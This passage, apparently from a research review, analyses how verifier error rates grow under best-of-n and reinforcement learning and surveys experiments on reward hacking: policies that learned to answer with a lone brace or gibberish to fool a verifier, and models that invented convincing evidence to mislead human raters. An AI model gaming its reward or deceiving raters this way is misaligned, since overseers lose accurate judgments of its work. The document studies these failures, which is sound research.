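If a verifier misjudges 5% of outputs, the chance that best-of-n returns a misjudged output is at most 40% at n = 10, 64% at n = 20 and 99.4% at n = 100. A 5% error rate therefore guarantees little at n = 20. Nobody can prove a tighter limit from the error rate alone, because the verifier might give its highest scores to the outputs it misjudges. Best-of-n would then return a misjudged output every time it drew one.

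The limit also holds for an average over many prompts, but the error rate depends heavily on how the errors are spread over the prompts. The worst case is a verifier that misjudges 5% of the outputs to every prompt. If it instead misjudges all the outputs to 5% of the prompts and none of the others, its error rate stays at 5% for any n.

It also helps to know how many of the errors are false acceptances. If these make up only 1% of all outputs and the other 4% are false rejections, best-of-20 returns a wrong but accepted output at most 18% of the time. Iyengar proves a similar limit for submitting a random accepted output out of N. False acceptances lower the chance of success by at most N times the false acceptance rate, compared with an otherwise identical verifier that never accepts a wrong output. With a rate of 0.5% and ten outputs, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. The proof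 assumes that the outputs for each problem are independent.

### How many labels a guarantee takes

The developer has only an estimate of the original error rate. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 independently drawn outputs with reference labels. If its true error rate were 0.1%, it would make no mistakes on a test of this size only about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%.

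Multiplying by n gives a limit of 10% at n = 100 and no guarantee at n = 1,000. The more exact formula gives 9.5% and 63%. For m labels without an error, the two steps combine into

$$\text{error rate after best-of-}n \;\le\; 1-0.05^{\,n/m}$$

with 95% confidence. Only the ratio of labels to draws matters. Three labels per draw give a limit of 63%, 30 give 9.5% and 300 give 1%. To prove that a verifier errs on at most 1% of the winners at n = 100, a developer needs about 30,000 labels without a single error, and at n = 1,000 about 300,000. One error among 3,000 labels raises the limit at n = 100 from 9.5% to about 15%.

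The reference labels must also have a lower error rate than the one the developer wants to prove for the verifier, because a mistake that the raters and the verifier both make won't show up as an error.

### Training and the KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has no built-in cap, like the n in best-of-n sampling, on how much more common an output can become. Developers often track the KL divergence between the policy and the original generator instead, and keeping it small also limits the error rate.

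To derive the limit, sort all outputs into two groups, the misjudged and the rightly judged. The original generator produces a share ε of misjudged outputs, and the policy produces a share q. If we ignore all changes within each group and compare only the group totals, the KL divergence can only get smaller. Therefore

$$q\,\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

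where π is the policy and π₀ the original generator. The largest q that satisfies this inequality is the highest possible error rate. For q = 1, the left side equals ln(1/ε), so a KL divergence of that size or more rules nothing out. For an error rate of 5%, this happens at ln 20, or about 3 nats.

| KL divergence | Original error rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 17% | 8% | 3.7% |
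| 1 nat | 56% | 36% | 22% |
| 2 nats | 82% | 58% | 39% |
| 3 nats | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| 5 nats | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The same limit holds for averages over prompts, provided the policy answers the same mix of prompts as the original generator. The KL divergence must be for whole outputs, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

A policy can reach every value in the table by making all misjudged outputs more common by one factor and all the others less common by another. The two sides of the inequality are then equal, so no better limit is possible without information about which outputs the verifier misjudges. Such a policy is plausible, because the optimal policy under a KL penalty behaves this way if the verifier gives all misjudged outputs the same extra reward. In the earlier example, the share of a flawed output with a reward advantage of 7β rose from 0.1% to 52%.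 The KL divergence of that policy is about 2.9 nats, and no policy with the same divergence could produce the flaw more often.

Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, so the three limits can be compared. Beirami and colleagues showed that this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.05 nats at n = 20 and 3.62 nats at n = 100. Their proof assumes that the generator has finitely many possible outputs and that no two outputs to a prompt have the same score. The formula is almost exact when each output is very rare, as with long texts.

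| Original error rate and n | n times the error rate | From the KL divergence | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, n = 20 | 100% | 83% | 64% |
| 0.1%, n = 100 | 10% | 62% | 9.5% |
| 0.1%, n = 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 63% |

For rare errors, the KL divergence gives a much weaker limit than the factor n does for best-of-n. It is an average over the policy's outputs, so a policy can make a few outputs hundreds of times as common while its KL divergence stays at 2 or 3 nats, whereas best-of-100 can make any output at most 100 times as common.

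Long training runs usually go far beyond the range where the KL limit is useful. Some policies in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments moved tens of nats from their starting point. At 20 nats, the limit is 100% unless the original error rate is below two in a billion.

### Reweighting old labels

These limits use nothing but the original error rate. A developer who can also calculate the density ratio of each labeled output can estimate the new error rate instead of assuming the worst. For m labeled outputs, let eᵢ be 1 if the verifier misjudged output i and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be the output's density ratio. The estimate is

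$$\text{estimated error rate after} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,e_i$$

A verifier's accuracy on an optimized generator's outputs can be estimated by reweighting m labeled outputs from the original generator. Each output's weight w is its probability under the optimized generator divided by its probability under the original. The estimate is right on average, provided the original generator could have produced everything the optimized one produces. But a few outputs with large weights may dominate the sum, so the m labels contain less information than m labels on optimized outputs would. A common rule of thumb takes the effective sample size to be m divided by the average of w² over the original outputs.

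For best-of-n with continuous scores, the density ratio w is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of raw outputs with a lower score. Since u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1). At n = 100 this is about 50, so 2,000 labels on raw outputs are about as informative as 40 labels on winners. This is because 87% of the winners come from the top 2% of scores, and only about 40 of the 2,000 labeled outputs score that high. If the true error rate after selection is 10%, the estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for 2,000 labels on winners. Labeling winners directly requires generating 100 outputs per label, but that may cost less than the expert's time.

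Reweighting fails after long training. The average of w² over the original outputs equals the average of w over the policy's outputs, which is at least e to the power of the KL divergence. At 3 nats, 2,000 labels are therefore worth at most 100, and at 10 nats they are worth less than a tenth of one label. The estimate will then usually be far too low, because the labeled outputs don't include the ones the policy now favors.

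Comparisons between two outputs lose their value twice as fast as judgments of single outputs, because each comparison is weighted by the product of two density ratios. Ackermann and colleagues sampled 278,496 pairs of outputs for their summarization experiments. By the same calculation, those pairs would be worth at most one comparison after the policy had moved 6.3 nats.

Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling, uses the density ratios to retrain the reward model rather than to measure it. After every 100,000 training samples, they fit a new reward model to the reweighted old comparisons and then continue training the policy. They prove that with enough comparisons, the new reward model comes close to the best one that its architecture allows for the current policy's outputs. They assume independent comparisons, a bounded training loss and density ratios no larger than W. Their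 bound on the gap between the new model and the best one is proportional to W and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a W of 100 requires roughly 10,000 times as many comparisons as a W of 1 for the same guarantee.

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore replaced the true weights with nearly equal ones by raising the ratios to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original generator.

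The method still worked better than ordinary training. With a one-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of the policy's summaries that beat reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, according to a larger reward model used in place of human raters. But in a separate comparison with one run per method, changing the KL penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain seems to come from the penalty, and the results don't show that reweighting can make old labels usable after a large shift.

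### Low error and high regret

A developer wants an accurate verifier in order to train a good policy. Regret is the difference in true quality between the best possible policy and the one that training produces. A reward model with a very low error rate can still lead to very high regret.

Suppose a reward model gives every correct output a reward of 1 and every wrong output 0, except for one wrong output that gets 2. If the original generator produces that output once in a million samples, the reward model's error rate on the generator's samples is 0.0001%. Yet the policy with the highest average reward produces only that output, so it is never correct. This policy's KL divergence from the original generator is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which is well within the range of real training runs.

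Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model's poor fit to the later outputs can also cause regret, even with unlimited data. Their inequality doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be tiny or, as in the example, total.

Verifiers that only accept or reject are safer in this respect, because as the KL penalty approaches zero, the ideal policy comes close to simply filtering out the outputs the verifier rejects. If the verifier errs on a share ε of the outputs to a prompt and accepts a share s of them, at most ε/s of the accepted outputs are wrong. With a 5% error rate, that is at most 10% when the verifier accepts half of the outputs and at most 50% when it accepts a tenth. The risk is therefore greatest on hard prompts, where the verifier accepts few outputs. The bound doesn't apply to a policy that settles on one accepted output, since that output may be one of the wrong ones.

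*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this kind of verifier when the developer also caps the drift from the original generator. The cap, B, applies to the average density ratio over the new outputs. The paper measures how far a sampling method falls short of the best result a perfect verifier would allow under the same cap. As the cap loosens, the shortfall first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally levels off. If a checker is right on 90% of both correct and wrong outputs and the generator is correct 20% of the time, drawing outputs until the checker accepts one leaves a final shortfall of 31 percentage points. This matches the earlier filter example, in which 69% of accepted outputs are correct.

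The formula of Mukherjee and colleagues for the largest share that any group of outputs can reach under the cap also applies to the misjudged ones:

$$\text{error rate after} \;\le\; \varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(B-1)}$$

If the density ratio averaged over the new outputs is at most B, an original error rate of 5% can rise to as much as 27% at B = 2 and 100% at B = 20. The same average determines the effective sample size, so with a cap of 2, the effective sample size is at least half the number of old labels.

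### The top of the ROC curve

The ROC curve contains much more information than an error rate. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single prompt, the curve and the generator's share of correct outputs completely determine the accuracy of best-of-n. Let θ be the share of correct outputs, and let T(a) be the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts when the threshold lets through a share a of the wrong ones. Then, for n of at least 2,

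$$P(\text{winner correct}) = 1-n(1-\theta)\int_0^1 L(a)^{n-1}\,da$$

where L(a) = (1 − θ)(1 − a) + θ(1 − T(a)) is the share of all raw outputs that score below the threshold. The theorem assumes independent draws, outputs that are either correct or wrong, and scores that are either discrete or have a density.

When n is large, L(a)ⁿ⁻¹ is practically zero unless L(a) is close to 1. This happens only at very strict thresholds, which reject almost everything, so the rest of the curve stops mattering. If the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, with a slope of k, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

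$$\frac{k\,\theta}{k\,\theta+1-\theta}$$

The slope k is how many times more likely a correct output is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. For a generator that is correct 20% of the time, a slope of 36 leads to an accuracy of 90%, while a slope of 4 leads to only 50%. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the accuracy approaches 100%.

The area under the curve doesn't determine this slope. The verifier described earlier ranks the 0.1% of outputs with a particular flaw first, correct outputs second and all others last. When 20% of outputs are correct, its area under the curve is 0.999, but the curve's slope at the origin is 0, so best-of-n accuracy approaches zero as n grows.

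| | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier with the rare flaw | 36% | 88% | 37% |
| Perfect verifier | 36% | 89% | 100% |

At n = 2, accuracy depends only on θ and the area under the curve, so a test there barely distinguishes two verifiers with nearly equal areas. Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem extends to larger n. For any verifier whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as n grows, and any n up to which a developer has tested it, two other verifiers exist that give practically the same results up to that n, one with accuracy that then approaches 0% and one with accuracy that approaches 100%.

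Accuracy can't fall as n grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a higher score is always at least as strong a sign of correctness as a lower one. A developer who knows the curve is concave can rule out a collapse, but still can't predict how much accuracy will rise. Concavity is also hard to check, because a collapse may come from a few of the highest-scoring outputs.

Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of a few school mathematics questions and had language models score them. On one question, best-of-n accuracy was almost the same across verifiers up to n = 3, then diverged. Over a full set of such questions, a verifier with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at small n but fell behind at larger n. The formula closely matched the single-question results. However, the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curves and to simulate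 best-of-n, so the match confirms the formula but doesn't show that it can forecast results from separate data.

Dorner and colleagues suggest that the same limit may apply to reinforcement learning with a verifier that only accepts or rejects. But a real policy can also learn to write outputs that were too rare to affect the measured curve.

### Whether worst cases matter in practice

One objection to all these limits is that real errors aren't concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs, where optimization does the most harm. A 5% error rate can rise to 64% after best-of-20 only if the verifier ranks every misjudged output above all the others. If the misjudged outputs all score in the bottom half, best-of-20 returns one at most once in a million times. If errors are unrelated to the scores, the error rate stays at 5%. Random errors also do limited harm in training. Gupta and Joshi describe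 an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors.

Forecasts can also do much better than worst-case limits. Iyengar fitted a model of the verifier's errors to between 8 and 64 labeled outputs per problem, then predicted the success rate with up to 8,192 outputs. On a set of programming problems with real tests as the verifier, the predictions were off by an average of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a power law extended from the same data. These forecasts work because they make assumptions beyond an error rate, including how error rates vary between problems. They were less successful for software repairs chosen by the highest verifier score, where the average error was 3.3 points, twice that of the power law, even though the predictions went no further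 than 16 outputs.

The limits are poor predictions, as the objection says, but they are meant to show what can be proved from a held-out figure. They would be needlessly pessimistic if verifiers' errors were unrelated to their scores. But false acceptances have high scores by definition, and someone who looks for them can find more. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a software benchmark in which an attacker tried to get a program repair known to be wrong past the tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when allowed to keep trying.

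A developer can test the belief that a verifier's errors are harmless by labeling the outputs it scores highest. If 300 independent winners of best-of-100 contain no errors, the error rate after selection is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Establishing the same bound from ordinary outputs would take about 30,000 labels.

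## What happened to verifiers' accuracy during optimization

Worst-case limits show how far a verifier's accuracy could fall during optimization. Researchers measure the actual change by training a policy on one verifier's verdicts and having a more reliable verifier judge the same outputs at regular intervals. In some experiments, false acceptances multiplied until the policy was no better than before training, while in others they didn't increase at all.

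Most of the experiments report two averages, the reward from the verifier used in training and the reward that the more reliable verifier, called the reference or oracle, would have given. If both give only 1 or 0, then

$$\text{training reward} - \text{reference reward} = \text{share falsely accepted} - \text{share falsely rejected}$$

where both shares are of all outputs. A gap of 0.2 therefore means that the verifier is wrong about at least 20% of the outputs. A gap of zero guarantees much less, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. But if the gap stays near zero throughout training, the two kinds of error would have to grow in step to hide a decline, which is unlikely.

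### A more accurate verifier that made a worse reward

Huang and colleagues trained the policy Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. The HuggingFace rule-based checker judged each answer first. Such checkers reject many correct answers, so a language model then judged any answer the checker had rejected. An answer earned the reward if either verifier accepted it.

The second opinion first came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, which the researchers then fine-tuned to try to improve it. A stronger model wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 problems, GPT-4o labeled the answers, and the small model wrote eight verdicts on each answer. The researchers trained the small model on about 20,000 verdicts that matched GPT-4o's labels. On separate answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, precision (the share of accepted answers that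 were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and recall (the share of correct answers accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

To check for exploitation, the researchers regularly sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o judge them. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward and GPT-4o's reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, GPT-4o's reward fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish.

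The same thing happened on two other training sets. On harder mathematics problems, the rewards diverged at around step 400. On general science problems, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the gap reached roughly 0.2, so at least a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. The policy trained on the general science problems scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% for a policy trained with the rule-based checker alone.

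The static test could hardly have revealed this, because its answers came from a strong reasoning model's attempts to solve the problems, and such attempts would be unlikely to produce a brace as the answer. On those answers, the two-stage system scored almost the same before and after fine-tuning. Its precision on the main training set's problems went from 0.986 to 0.983, and its recall from 0.968 to 0.973.

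Fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the failure, because the prompts differed too. The original model received only the two answers to compare, with an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. The fine-tuned model received the question as well as the answers, with a list of steps to follow.

### Three tests that disagree

*No Free Checker* lists three ways researchers validate a verifier. They measure its agreement with labels on a fixed set, the quality of the policy it trains, or its behavior when someone searches for inputs that fool it. Huang and colleagues used all three on overlapping sets of verifiers. For the search, they wrote 13 kinds of wrong answers to 471 problems, including the lone symbols and gibberish that the policy had learned to produce.

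| Verifier giving the second opinion | Precision | Recall | Accepts lone symbols | Accepts gibberish | Policy's benchmark average | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 57.3 | no |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 55.6 | yes |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 57.0 | no |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | – | no |

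Precision and recall are averages over four datasets, and the benchmark average comes from the best checkpoint of each run. With the rule-based checker alone, the policy reached a benchmark average of 55.0.

General-verifier and xVerify-3B, two verifiers that other groups had trained, both have a precision of 0.90. But when wrong answers came with an explanation, general-verifier accepted 28.5% of them as correct, while xVerify-3B accepted 1.1%. During training with xVerify-3B, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's reward never exceeded 0.004. The policy's score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose to 21.7% by the last steps without collapsing.

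Huang and colleagues attribute this to xVerify giving its verdict directly, while the other three verifiers first write out reasoning, which a misleading answer can steer. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because a version of xVerify with half a billion parameters also resisted nearly every attack. The researchers report only one training run with a verifier of this type, so its advantage in training is less certain than its advantage in the attack tests.

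The attack tests didn't predict which verifiers the policy would exploit either. General-verifier accepted gibberish more often than the fine-tuned model did, yet the policy never exploited it. On the harder mathematics problems, training with General-verifier produced a better policy than training with the rule-based checker, with an average of 60.6 compared with 58.7. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted lone symbols almost as often as its fine-tuned version and gave the best result in the table. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find its flaws. A stronger policy or a longer run might expose them.

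### The reference is a verifier too

These results depend on GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o agreed with two volunteers' labels at a kappa of 0.93, but on 1,000 ordinary answers that no policy had optimized. Its accuracy on answers from late in training is therefore unknown, for the same reason that the fine-tuned verifier's was.

Evidence suggests that GPT-4o makes some of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols and stock opening phrases led GPT-4o to accept wrong answers 14.6% of the time on average. If GPT-4o accepted some of the braces and gibberish, the fine-tuned verifier did even worse than the reported gap suggests, so the main finding holds. Errors by GPT-4o are a bigger problem for the xVerify-3B result, because an answer that fooled both verifiers would not create a gap between them. The rising AIME24 score makes this unlikely, since those problems have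 known answers.

In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained policies on judges that reason at length before scoring. The policies' outputs also fooled the stronger reference judge that was supposed to reveal exploitation, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Human raters and persuasive mistakes

The best-known measurement of this kind with human raters is from 2024 and used models that are now old. Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models, one to answer questions about long passages (from the QuALITY dataset) and one to write programs (from APPS). They compared how often raters accepted wrong outputs from the models before and after training.

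To make the comparison fair, the researchers hid which model had written each output and never showed a rater the same question twice. They calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that both models had got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the results.

| Task and training reward | Raters' false acceptance rate | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
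| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False acceptances rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs, while the outputs were correct barely more often than before. After optimization, the raters in the first row were wrong more than half the time.

The policies learned from substitutes for the raters' verdicts, such as the two-test check for programs, rather than directly from the verdicts. Wrong outputs that scored well on these substitutes also fooled people. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater tried, but after training, wrong programs often passed all of a rater's tests. On the questions, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more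 convincing evidence.

The raters didn't become careless, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Greater model ability doesn't explain the change in accuracy either, because the models hardly improved. Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward, and these models' wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This comparison is close to the control that separates exploitation of a verifier from the effects of a stronger generator.

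The same study also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them (an area under the ROC curve of 0.993), but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

### What the critics found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found serious problems with the question-answering task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't check an answer against it and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy saw only the opening of each passage. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll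 repeated the training, each policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then repaired the setup that used the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer language model, and having the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

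Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. However, the raters in their study had the passage, and the original paper doesn't mention that the reward model lacked it.

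The critics question how typical the training was. They didn't repeat the human study, and nothing they found suggests that the false acceptance rates are wrong. The experiment still shows that raters' accuracy can fall sharply when a policy is trained to get a similar verifier to accept its outputs. But a policy that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by becoming more persuasive, so the 24-point rise in false acceptances probably overstates what would happen in a well-built system.

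The programming result is harder to dismiss. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and limiting outputs to 384 tokens (word fragments) may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. But this part of the study had only ten raters, and the evidence that individual raters got worse has borderline statistical significance (p = 0.049).

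### A weak judge and a strong judge of medical answers

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, such as naming a drug's main side effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics for medical and science questions to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward for each answer was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. The researchers compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three stronger models from different companies served as the reference.

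On the untrained policy's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria. It wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The strong judge agreed on 92.1%.

The researchers then checked the policy's answers every 25 iterations for criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise in medicine.

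These percentages differ from the judge's error rate and could rise even if the judge made no more mistakes than before. Suppose an early check finds 100 new credits, 61 right and 39 wrong. If the policy later has fewer genuine improvements left to make and gains only 21 right credits but still 39 wrong ones, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65% (39 out of 60).

Other evidence shows that the weak judge's mistakes did accumulate. The reward it gave kept rising while the panel's leveled off, which can happen only if false credits grew relative to false rejections. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

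The strong judge also made mistakes, but they didn't become more common. Throughout training, 15% to 21% of its new credits were wrong in medicine, and 19% to 28% were wrong in science. Its reward tracked the panel's closely, and the policy's HealthBench score was still improving at the end.

The weak judge made more mistakes as training went on, but the kinds of mistake stayed the same. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 53,447 cases, drawn from all the runs, in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge assumed something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges. An audit of ordinary answers could therefore have revealed the kinds of mistake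 that later became more common. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the policy produced answers unlike anything in the held-out test.

The strong judge's stability also depends on what counts as a correct verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that judges comparing whole answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers covered more of the criteria but were less factually correct and less concise. The strong judge's verdicts on individual criteria remained fairly accurate while the answers got worse in ways the rubric didn't mention.

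### When the policy grades itself

Some developers train a policy without an answer key, using a vote among the policy's own outputs as the verifier. They sample several answers to each problem, treat the most common one as correct, and reward every answer that matches it.

Such rewards can be accurate at first. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. To see how, suppose the policy gives ten wrong answers to a problem, two of them identical and the other eight all different. The vote wrongly rewards the matching pair and rightly rejects the other eight, so it is 80% accurate. But training makes the policy give the most common answer more often. If all ten answers become the same wrong one, the vote rewards them all and its accuracy falls to 0%.

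Gupta and Joshi report that in one run in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in some 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. With every self-grading method in that study, training on a large set of problems eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

This decline differs in kind from the others because a vote's verdict on an answer depends on the other answers in the group. The verifier's error function therefore changes as the policy changes, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.48 doesn't show how much accuracy a fixed verifier would lose.

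*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training remained stable on up to 128 problems but consistently collapsed on 512 or more. It attributes this to the parameters that all problems share. A change that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as toward a favorite number, earns reward on all the problems at once, whereas a change that helps with only one problem earns reward only on that one.

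### Faulty tests that stayed equally faulty

The same idea may explain why some flaws don't spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, false acceptances didn't grow over 800 steps. The faulty programming tests affected only certain tasks, and a program that wrongly passes one task's weak tests is usually useless on another. But Huang and colleagues' verifier could accept a lone brace as the answer to many different problems, so each acceptance made the model more likely to give that answer on all of them.

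Gupta and Joshi report that auditing 16 sampled programs per task before training predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances. The audit worked partly because the policy kept making roughly the same mistakes during training.

The faults were also milder than they first appeared. Stricter tests had flagged many accepted programs as wrong, but inspection found that only about half of those were. The experiment therefore shows that modest, task-specific faults can remain harmless, but not that a policy would leave a fault unexploited if it worked on every task.

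### What researchers haven't measured

Gupta and Joshi conclude that tests on fixed outputs may understate how often a policy produces exploitable false acceptances, but add that "this has not been measured directly in RL". For verifiers with an answer key or a set of tests, they say it is a hypothesis that error rates change during training. Their main evidence is that Qwen2.5-72B accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators, but none of those generators had trained on its verdicts.

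The experiments described here only partly fill this gap. Huang and colleagues report the difference between two rewards, which combines false acceptances and false rejections in one number. Mahmoud and colleagues report wrong credits only among new credits. To measure the change directly, researchers would have to label a sample of outputs at several points in training and calculate both error rates each time. The labels would have to stay accurate even as the policy learns new ways to fool the verifier.

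The existing evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Several important results come from a single run. Models from other families sometimes behave differently. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B mostly did not learn an exploit that Qwen models of similar size learned.

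### Choosing between verifiers

Developers often have to pick one verifier out of several, but they seldom need to know its exact accuracy after training. Held-out accuracy could be good enough for choosing between verifiers even if they all become less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that more accurate judges lead to better policies. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a policy, while training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made it worse. Similarly, Mahmoud and colleagues' judge with 92% agreement led to a better policy than their judge with 83%.

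Research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. In 2021, Miller and colleagues tested many classifiers on images from their original source and on images from new sources. Accuracy usually fell on the new images, but the classifiers' ranking mostly stayed the same, and accuracy on the original images often predicted accuracy on the new ones. The pattern held for many natural changes in the images but failed for some kinds of change.

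Unlike these natural changes, optimization can give each verifier different outputs to judge. Miller and colleagues tested all the classifiers on the same new images. When developers train a separate policy on each verifier, training adapts each policy's outputs to that verifier's weaknesses. Suppose one verifier is 95% accurate but accepts a lone brace as the answer to any problem, and another is 90% accurate and always rejects it. The first will probably do better on any ordinary collection of answers. But its policy can learn to answer every problem with a brace, which would reduce the verifier's accuracy to zero, while the other verifier's policy would get no reward for a brace.

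In several experiments, the verifier with higher held-out accuracy produced a worse policy, or one that was only slightly better. Fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier more accurate, but the policy trained with it got worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that is less accurate than specialized reward models on RewardBench but trains better policies. They also report that xVerify is far more accurate than a common rule-based checker on fixed answers, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.8 points higher.

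Pairwise accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved that a policy can improve very slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the model gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows a related effect. Suppose 20% of outputs are correct and the penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.1. A reward model that scores every correct output 1 point above every wrong one raises the share of correct outputs to over 99.9%. If the difference is only 0.01 points, the share rises to less than 22%, although both models have a pairwise accuracy of 100%.

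Developers can fix the problem in this example by rescaling the scores, and many training algorithms do so automatically. But how much the scores vary also depends on which outputs the policy writes. Razin and colleagues found that, as a result, the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

The quality of the trained policy isn't a perfect measure of a verifier either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on newer problems. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the older problems before. A difference of one or two points between policies trained on two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that one verifier is better, especially if it comes from a Qwen model on an old benchmark.

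So held-out accuracy seems useful for ruling out a verifier that is much worse than its competitors, as when one has 81% accuracy and another has 92%. It is a poor basis for choosing between verifiers that are only a few points apart or that work in different ways.

### A correct ranking with the wrong numbers

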